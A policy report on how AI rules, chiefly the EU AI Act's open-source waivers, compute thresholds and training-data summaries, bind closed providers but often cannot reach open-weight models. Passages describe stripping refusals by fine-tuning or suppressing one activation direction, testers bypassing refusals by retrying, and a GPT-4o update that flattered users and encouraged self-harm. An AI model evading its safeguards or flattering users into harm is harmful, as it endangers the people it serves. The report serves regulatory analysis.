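# Rules that bind closed AI providers but often cannot reach open-weight models

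## Open weights, hosted models and what makes a rule enforceable

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters of a closed model stay with its developer or with hosts the developer has licensed, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. Many AI rules assume a closed model, run by a company that controls the machines, earns money from the model, and can change it or switch it off. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, some of these rules no longer apply, some apply but have no effect, and some require things the developer can no longer do.

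### Weights, hosting and downloading

A model's parameters, which engineers usually call weights, are numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model predicts text well, and they end up storing much of what the model has learned (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

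A hosted model runs on the provider's servers. The user sends a request and gets back an answer, both of which the provider can read, and never possesses the model. With a downloaded model, the user copies the weight files to their own machine or a rented one and runs the model there, so nothing has to pass through the developer. The user can also train the model further on new data (fine-tuning), edit the weights directly or merge them with another model's, and then publish the result as a derivative model.

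The distinction between open-weight and hosted models is less sharp for the largest models, because few people own hardware that can run trillions of parameters. Other companies download the weights and sell access. *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists more than a dozen hosts for Kimi K3.1 Pro besides its developer, Moonshot. Each host can monitor and filter its own service, but Moonshot cannot do this for them. A customer who dislikes one host's filters can switch to another host or rent machines and run the model themselves.

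Publishing a model's weights also falls short of making it open source. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access: no outside use, apps, APIs, hosted fine-tuning, downloadable weights, weights with training data and code but restrictions on use, and the same release without restrictions. Most models called "open source" are released only as weights. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is free to download, but Artificial Analysis notes that its licence restricts commercial use. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the document meant to describe its training data. These differences can matter in law, because an exemption may depend on the licence and a disclosure duty may depend on the data. But a developer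 loses control of a model by publishing its weights, whatever the licence says and however much of the training data is disclosed.

### Who publishes the leading models, and why

In late 2026, most publishers of leading open-weight models are Chinese. The top twelve entries in Artificial Analysis' table of large open-weight models come from nine Chinese developers, with Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai at the top. But Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small ranks just behind the Chinese leaders in the same firm's ranking of open-weight models of every size, *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models"). OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight families but keep their most capable models closed. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

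A shortage of computing power partly explains why a company would give away an expensive product. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, argues that publishing a model lets such a company use the capacity that other hosts have already built. American export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022, which makes this strategy more attractive, though Chan does not think the controls fully explain it. Wide adoption also brings influence to a company younger and poorer than its American rivals.

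Companies can keep earning money from a model after publishing it. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and API access while others host the same model, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) lists cloud services, agent platforms and fine-tuning as sources of income for Chinese firms generally. Publication also has a political motive. President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the state news agency, Xinhua, presents open weights as a way for poorer countries to get advanced AI cheaply. State media have an obvious interest in promoting that account, but Chinese models are widely downloaded. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cites data from Hugging Face, the largest website for distributing model files, showing that they made up 41 percent of downloads over the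 preceding year.

### What openness gives its users

Most of the benefits of open weights, like the risks, arise because users can run the model without going through the developer. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own premises, even offline, without sending confidential files to anyone. It can also build on a model that no provider can alter or discontinue, an advantage that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. With a hosted model, a provider's policy change or commercial decision can break a product overnight.

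Users can also adapt the model to work that its developer had no reason to prioritise. AI Singapore built a model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The Xinhua report *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (吴, 2026) describes how Harvey, an American legal AI company, trained Kimi K3 for about two months in some 1,750 simulated legal work environments. The resulting model fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as the original. Harvey avoided the cost of training a large model from scratch, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models.

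Open weights let researchers examine a model's internals, which an API rarely allows. Some work on interpretability (the study of how a model computes its answers) requires the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that the field knows how shallow trained refusals are only because researchers could study open models directly. One group found that it could remove refusals by suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims, look for bias and security flaws, and attack a model with the tools that a real adversary would use. Network defenders can adapt a model to their own systems and run it during an incident without a provider's permission.

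Another argument for open weights is that they distribute power more widely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists lower barriers to entry, access for developing regions and more people with influence over AI among the benefits. An American industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software, which now underlies most of the internet. Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The letter also argues that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, since the model can be stolen and outsiders may never notice its failures.

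It is harder to say how large these benefits are. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues, in a framework co-written with the Chinese developer Z.ai, cite this judgement without saying that it is limited to such models. Their framework is about the most capable models, where that limit matters most.

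### The controls that end with release

A company that hosts a model can control it for as long as the service runs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls as monitoring, rate limits, detection of unusual activity, revocation of access, new safeguards, investigation of abuse and discontinuation, and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. The table covers each control and adds filters and content labels, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, as do Tse and colleagues.

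| Control | What a host can do | What happens on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | Turn away a customer or close an account | There is no account; whoever has the files can run them |
| Monitoring and investigation | Search traffic for abuse and trace it to a customer | The developer sees no traffic |
| Rate limits | Cap the number of requests | Only the user's hardware sets a cap |
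| Filters | Block dangerous requests and answers with separate software | The user switches the software off or never installs it |
| Content labels | Attach a watermark or metadata to each output | The user runs the model without the label or trains it away |
| Patches | Replace a faulty version for everyone at once | The old version keeps working, and updating is voluntary |
| Withdrawal | Shut the model down | Existing copies remain in use |

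Two OpenAI releases show the difference between closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which soon had more than three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could not have reversed this release if the same fault had turned up. A website such as Hugging Face can delete the files, which stops many casual users. But anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it and upload it elsewhere.

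A model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is one safeguard that remains when people download its weights, but it is weak. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Fine-tuning can remove the habit altogether, and not every user needs the skill to do this, because a single competent team can strip the safeguards and upload the altered model for everyone else. Thousands of such text models are already in circulation, according to Casper and colleagues, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Harm can also be accidental. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training, and a flaw in a popular base model passes into the products that others build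 on it.

Controls on hosted models also fail. Users have overridden safeguards through hosted fine-tuning services, and a provider that supplies other businesses through an API often knows little about what those businesses' customers do with the output. But a host can at least intervene once it learns of a problem, whereas the developer of a published model is largely limited to warning people and releasing a better version.

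### What an enforceable rule needs

Suppose a regulator wants a closed model to stop giving a certain kind of help. The regulator writes to the provider, which has staff, bank accounts or paying customers in the country, so ignoring the letter would be expensive. The provider can also comply, because every request still passes through servers that it or its licensed hosts run. A rule of this sort is enforceable only if the regulator can identify someone to address and has leverage over them through assets, staff, revenue or market access, and if they still control the model.

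After a developer publishes a model's weights, it is usually still easy to identify, but it controls only its own hosted service and its future releases. Whoever holds a copy controls that copy, and the regulator may not know who they are, or they may be in another country. Models also pass through several hands, as one group fine-tunes a model, another compresses it and a third builds a product on the result. Casper and colleagues observe that these chains, which often cross borders, make it harder to decide who is accountable for harm. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

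Governments' leverage over open-weight developers varies more than the developers' control over their released models. Users can download a model in a country where its developer has no office and sells nothing. But most leading open-weight developers do sell something, and a government can threaten that income wherever they have paying customers. Two developers with equally open models may therefore differ greatly in their exposure to the same law.

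A developer can meet some duties while the weights are still on its own servers, such as testing a model before release or publishing a description of its training data. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, vetted security partners examined the model first, wider access and an API followed, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A government with power over the developer can enforce such duties and fine a developer that skipped them, even though a fine can't recall published weights. But a duty to monitor use or correct faults requires the developer to keep control of the model for as long as the duty lasts.

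### Three ways a rule can miss

It follows that a rule which binds closed providers can miss open-weight models in three separate ways.

The law may waive a rule for open-weight models. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts providers of models released under a free and open licence from some of the duties it places on closed providers.

A rule may apply and still be unenforceable, because nobody can identify the person breaking it or make them comply. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models, which prohibited military use but did not prevent the models' alleged use for Chinese military purposes.

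A rule can be unenforceable because the developer is no longer able to obey it. A developer ordered to withdraw a published model can close its own service and delete its own files, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

Each failure needs a different repair. A legislature that regrets a waiver can repeal it. If a rule is unenforceable, the legislature has to find a better way to compel the person it addresses, or address someone else, such as a company that hosts the model. Heavier fines may persuade an unwilling developer to comply, but they don't help when the duty has become impossible. The legislature then has to make the duty apply before release or place it on someone who still controls a copy. The same rule can also fail differently for different developers. For example, if the rule requires developers to monitor a published model for misuse, one with offices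 in Europe may want to comply but be unable to see what happens on private machines, while one with no assets or sales there can ignore even the part of the duty it could fulfil, such as monitoring its own hosted service.

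## What the EU AI Act asks of open-weight providers and what it waives

The EU's AI Act contains two exemptions for open-source AI. Article 2(12) covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 53(2) covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and are built into such products by companies. Developers of open-weight models rely mainly on Article 53(2).

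The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026. It took effect on 27 July, delayed some key obligations and prohibited further practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It did not change the central rules on general-purpose models.

### The narrow exemption for systems

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text of Article 2(12), which exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. The exemption does not cover systems that count as high-risk or fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency duties). An open-source program for ranking job applicants is still covered by the Act, for example, because recruitment tools are classed as high-risk. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the exception "surprisingly limited".

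The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus, added a ban to Article 5 on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers openly licensed systems, but the recitals make some allowance for open releases. Under the recitals, when users get around a system's safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, with open-source release given as an example. Tracking misuse is suggested only for providers that keep "effective control", for instance through a website. The drafters evidently understood that a developer cannot patch a downloaded copy. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties or exemptions, so it is unclear how much a regulator would excuse.

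### Four duties for models, two of them waived

The Act's duties for models fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. They treat the developer who uploads the model as the provider, not the website that hosts the files. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

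The European Commission's *Article 53*, the text as consolidated after the omnibus, lists four duties:

- (a) Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.
- (b) Give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.
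- (c) Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the opt-outs by which rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining.
- (d) Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Article 53(2) waives (a) and (b) if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The copyright policy and the training-data summary are still required. The European Commission explains that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer complied with copyright law.

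Article 54 (as adopted in 2024 and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps the technical documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's requests. Regulators can address the representative instead of the provider. A representative who has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. Article 54(6) waives these requirements for open models on the same conditions as Article 53(2).

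Under the two waivers, a Chinese or American developer of a qualifying open model must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary, but it need not appoint anyone in the EU to answer for either. A closed model's provider in those countries has the same two duties and must also appoint an EU representative to check that it has fulfilled them.

The open provider still has to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3), and the Commission can still ask it for information, but those powers are less useful when the only contact is outside the EU. The official justification for the exemptions also doesn't fit the exemption from appointing an EU representative well. The Commission argues that a model with public weights, architecture and usage information is already transparent. That is a reason to require less documentation, but it doesn't explain why nobody in the EU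 should have to answer for the duties that openness does not satisfy. In the exemption's defence, much of a representative's work is checking and storing technical documentation that an exempt provider need not write. A small team giving a model away might also avoid the EU rather than pay for a representative, though the exemption is not limited to small teams.

### Which licences are free and open

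A provider cannot get the waiver just by calling its model open source. The European Commission requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and if any of these rights is missing, the waiver does not apply. It gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
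- a requirement to get an additional licence above a certain number of users;
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

These terms are common among well-known models. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so the licences fail the test even though this requirement affects only a few firms. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably fails as well because its licence restricts commercial use. Thinking Machines' Inkling uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no such terms.

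A licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. A developer may also verify who is downloading the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. The rules on safety restrictions are less clear. One paragraph of the guidelines allows no limits on use beyond attribution and sharing on similar terms, but a later one permits proportionate, objective restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. The later paragraph looks like a deliberate exception, but a provider whose licence prohibits many uses can't be sure that all of those prohibitions will be allowed.

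A provider also loses the waiver if it charges for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A provider counts as charging if it makes the model free for academic use but paid for commercial use, requires users to buy a support contract, or offers the model only on its own platform and makes users pay or view paid advertisements there. Collecting personal data as a condition of access generally counts too, unless the provider uses the data only for security.

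A developer can sell optional services, such as API access or premium tools, alongside its published weights and keep the exemption, provided that the model itself stays freely available. Most leading open-weight developers earn money this way, so the exemption is open to large commercial companies with paying customers in Europe.

A developer might also try to avoid the Act altogether by excluding the EU in its licence. If the exclusion is clear and another company outside the EU builds the model into a product that it sells in the EU, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The duties then fall on a business that did not train the model and may know little about its data.

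### The compute thresholds

The Act's duties depend heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The European Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly enough compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data. A narrow model stays outside the category however much compute it used. The Commission's guidelines give chess programs and speech transcribers as examples.

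The waivers end at a much higher level, when a general-purpose model presents systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which the omnibus also left unchanged, a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

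For a dense model, in which all the parameters take part in processing every piece of text, the guidelines estimate compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it.

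Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. The parameters that a token does not use perform no operations on it, so P should be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

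6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is about a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold, so the choice of P can determine which rules apply. The guidelines let providers use any method that they believe gives an estimate accurate to within 30 percent.

A provider can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines' example assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over three weeks.

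The formula can understate the compute that legally counts toward a model's total. To decide whether a model presents systemic risk, the provider has to count the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded examples. It can leave out evaluations and failed experiments. When a smaller model is trained on a larger model's outputs (distillation), the provider can also leave out the compute that trained the larger model. A distilled open model may therefore stay below the threshold with abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch. The Commission can address this by designating models based on their capabilities, but it has to notice them and act.

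### Open-weight models above the line

Open-weight models had passed the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold by 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

The largest open-weight models of 2026 are probably above the 10^25 FLOP threshold too. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion total parameters. If the same share of them were active as in DeepSeek-V3, around 154 billion, training would pass the threshold after about 11 trillion tokens, fewer than DeepSeek-V3 used. With half that share active, it would take about 22 trillion. The annex to the guidelines includes a model of only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, so 22 trillion would not be extraordinary. This is an estimate from size alone, and a firm answer depends on how many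 parameters are active and how many tokens Moonshot used.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which may be before training starts. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk category. This is sensible for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

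Above the systemic-risk threshold, an open licence no longer exempts the provider from writing the technical documentation, informing companies that build on the model and, if the provider is based outside the EU, appointing a representative. The provider must also meet the safety duties of Article 55, which include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

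The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. According to the European Commission, they become the provider of the new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone training all of the model's parameters in the ordinary way would reach that after about 4.9 trillion tokens, a third of the number used in the original training. Few modifications come close to this, and the Commission acknowledges that the criterion is meant mainly for the future.

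When modifiers neither know nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The second threshold is low enough that, if DeepSeek had kept its training figures secret, a company fine-tuning V3 could have become a provider after about 150 billion tokens instead of 4.9 trillion. A developer's secrecy can therefore create duties for those who build on its model, while the open-source waiver frees the developer from having to give them documentation.

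Those duties cover only the modification. The new provider documents what it changed, and its copyright policy and training-data summary cover only the data it added. However, if the original model presented systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, and the new provider must also meet the safety duties.

Compute is a poor guide to some of the changes that matter most. Removing a model's trained refusals can take a tiny fraction of the original compute and leave the model far more willing to help with an attack. Someone who does this to a systemic-risk model and publishes the result falls far below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still rely on the underlying principle, since the threshold is only indicative and the modification may have significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But a modifier who relies on the threshold would conclude that the Act's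 duties for models do not apply, and would usually be right.

### Four models under the same rules

The table shows how the rules apply to four models. The first is a closed commercial model from a company outside the EU, and the second is a Chinese open-weight model with a qualifying licence. Both used as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. The third is a Chinese open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the fourth is a hobbyist's fine-tuned version of a small open-weight model.

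| Duty | Closed, below the line | Open, below the line | Open, above the line | Hobbyist's fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | Waived | Yes | No |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes | No |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Representative in the EU | Yes | Waived | Yes | No |
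| Notification and systemic-risk duties | No | No | Yes | No |

The first two models could be identical except for how their developers released them, but the open model's developer has three fewer duties. Adding a user cap to the licence would bring back all three. DeepSeek-V3's developer has longer to comply than the developer of a new model would, because the deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 is 2 August 2027.

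The third provider has the same legal duties as a closed competitor of the same size. Any advantage it has comes about because those duties are hard to enforce, or because some of them become impossible to perform once the weights are public.

Suppose the hobbyist trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens of fan fiction. This takes about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Even the strictest version of the one-third threshold is some 14,000 times higher, so the duties don't apply. The Act also covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. That probably includes a company that publishes a free model to attract customers, but not a person sharing one for fun.

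### Is the waiver justified?

The Act's recitals, which the European Commission cites, give two reasons for the waiver. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already makes a model highly transparent. A company that wants to build on an open-weight model can run it, test it and inspect its internals, which it could not do with only a closed provider's documentation. The waiver also spares developers paperwork for users they have no contact with. The waiver is modest because it leaves the copyright duties in place and does not apply to the models that the Act treats as most dangerous.

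The transparency argument is incomplete because weights don't reveal how a developer tested its model or what its evaluations found, both of which the waived documentation has to include. A European company building a high-risk system on an open model still has to meet its own duties under the Act, but it may get nothing more from the developer than public notes on the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements.

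Critics also object that the waiver rewards open-washing, the practice of presenting models as open when they are open in name only. inno3's *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by a French consultancy, argues that the Act's wording interprets open-source AI narrowly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024 that requires the training code and detailed information about the training data, as well as the weights. The Act requires neither the code nor the data for the waiver, so a company can withhold both, call its model open source and still benefit from the waiver.

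This criticism is strongest against models with permissive licences and undisclosed training data, such as Inkling. The training-data summary is supposed to make up for the lack of disclosure, so the strength of the criticism depends partly on how much the summaries reveal. By contrast, models with restrictive licences fail the Commission's licence test and do not get the waiver, though developers may advertise them as open source.

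Article 53(2) does not require a provider to apply for the waiver or have its licence approved, so each provider decides for itself whether it passes the test. A foreign company that wrongly claims the waiver, by mistake or on purpose, will also fail to appoint the representative who should have caught the error. The EU could fix this and keep the rest of the exemption, because the waiver for representatives is a separate provision. It could require a representative from any foreign provider that sells services around its open model, and still exempt volunteers and researchers.

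## Training-data rules: opt-outs, public summaries and copyright claims

Under the AI Act's open-source waiver, developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Publishing the weights doesn't prevent them from doing either, but it affects how easily outsiders can check what they did and what a court can do about a breach.

Take a small publisher in Lisbon that posts the opening chapter of a new novel on its website and does not want AI companies to train on it.

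### Reserving the rights

Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining and keep the copy for as long as the mining requires. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The directive predates ChatGPT, but the AI Act's copyright duty refers directly to Article 4, which implies that the article can cover model training.

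The permission lapses if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". If the Lisbon publisher doesn't reserve its works, it can't object to commercial mining. A separate exception in Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research even if the rightsholder has reserved them.

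Publishers usually reserve rights over a website with robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages each crawler (a program that collects web pages) should avoid. It dates from 1994 and was meant for search engines. Crawlers can ignore it. It also applies to web addresses rather than works, so the publisher's file doesn't cover a copy of the chapter on a bookseller's site or in a pirate library. To keep AI companies out while staying visible in search results, the publisher has to know which AI crawlers exist and list each one by name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot.

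Several newer signals are meant to fix these problems. The TDM Reservation Protocol lets a site reserve mining rights without affecting search engines. Other schemes put the reservation in a file's metadata so that it stays with the file, but websites often strip metadata from uploads.

German courts have considered whether a sentence in a website's terms of use counts as a machine-readable opt-out. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled a huge list of links to captioned images. LAION had copied one of his photographs from a stock-photo site whose terms prohibited automated downloading. In 2024 the regional court in Hamburg suggested that ordinary language might be machine-readable, since software can now understand it. The higher regional court decided in December 2025 that the terms had not been machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made the copy. An opt-out's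 validity may therefore depend on what software could do when the copy was made.

The European Commission has been trying to settle which opt-out signals count. Providers can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to respecting robots.txt and following other appropriate machine-readable protocols. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) describes a consultation, open until January 2026, on which other protocols are technically workable and widely used. The Commission planned to agree on a list with developers and rightsholders, publish it, and review it at least every two years. It also intended the list to guide providers that had not signed the code. With such a list, publishers would know which signals to use, and developers would find it harder to claim that they had not recognised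 one.

### From the crawler to the dataset

The publisher's server logs who requested the chapter. If a crawler fetched it after the publisher had disallowed that crawler, the log is good evidence. But nobody else can see the log, and a crawler can send a false name.

The log often has no record of the developer, because the developer never visited the site. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that regularly adds new snapshots. If the publisher reserved its rights in 2026, a snapshot from 2024 may still contain the chapter. The Swiss AI Initiative, a group of public research institutions, addressed this problem when it built its open model Apertus. It applied websites' more recent robots.txt exclusions to older crawls and left out the excluded pages.

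A dataset's licence also offers little protection. Blankvoort (2026) notes in *Assessing data transparency* that many models train on openly licensed datasets that still contain copyrighted material. Whoever licensed the collection may have had no right to license everything in it.

Distillation can make it even harder to trace how the chapter reached a model, because a developer that trains on another model's outputs may pick up parts of the chapter without ever having a copy of it. The Act's template for training-data summaries includes a question about which models generated a provider's synthetic data, so in principle the publisher could identify the company behind the other model and check its summary too.

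Up to this point, the publisher has the same logs and the same gaps in its knowledge whether or not the developer will release the weights.

### What the public summary has to contain

The training-data summary is meant to fill some of those gaps. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a form with three parts. The first identifies the provider, the model and the kinds of data. The second covers the sources: public datasets, private or licensed datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. The third covers how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

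The form requires less detail than a rightsholder would want. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Hugging Face's SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, falls into the same band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The form requires more detail about websites. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that providers have to list those that supplied the most data. The template sets this at the top 10 percent of domains by volume of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. A newspaper with a large archive would probably make the list, but the Lisbon publisher might not.

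A provider must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the summary should appear on the provider's website and alongside the model on every public distribution channel, including an open-weight model's Hugging Face page. If the provider trains the model further, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference.

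If the summary says that the provider used Common Crawl and gives the snapshot, the publisher can look up its own site in Common Crawl's public index. Without the snapshot, the publisher can only guess whether its site was included. Even a complete summary is the provider's own account. Maynard notes that there is no official register of summaries and no outside audit, so nobody confirms a provider's statement that it did not use user data or crawled data. The AI Office can ask providers for more than the public sees, and its first requests in August 2026 covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

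California's AB 2013 is similar and has similar limits. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on one of their drawings might learn a dataset's name and when the data was collected, but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Even so, xAI asked a federal appeals court in November 2026 to stop the state from enforcing the law against it.

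### Who has published a summary

The summary duty began to apply to new models in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched providers' websites, model pages and technical reports for these summaries. By 12 January 2026 they had found five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

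They scored the five with 242 metrics, each a question about the document, such as whether it gives the provider's name. Each answer earned a full point, half a point or nothing, and answers to important questions counted for more. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

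| Model | Publisher of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft did not label its Phi-4 document as an AI Act summary, but the document followed much the same structure. To the question of whether it used public data, Microsoft replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Bria had an easier task than the others because it trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires little detail. One evaluator scored each document and a second checked the result, so the percentages are less exact than they look. They measure how well a provider filled in the form, and the evaluators could not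 check the answers against the training data.

All five models have downloadable weights, so the earliest summaries came from open-weight developers. But most of these developers already wanted to show their data, so their summaries are weak evidence of what a large commercial developer does when it publishes weights.

More providers published summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reports average grades of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers named well-known collections such as Common Crawl but not the version they used. No provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, so publishers could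 not tell which names to put in robots.txt.

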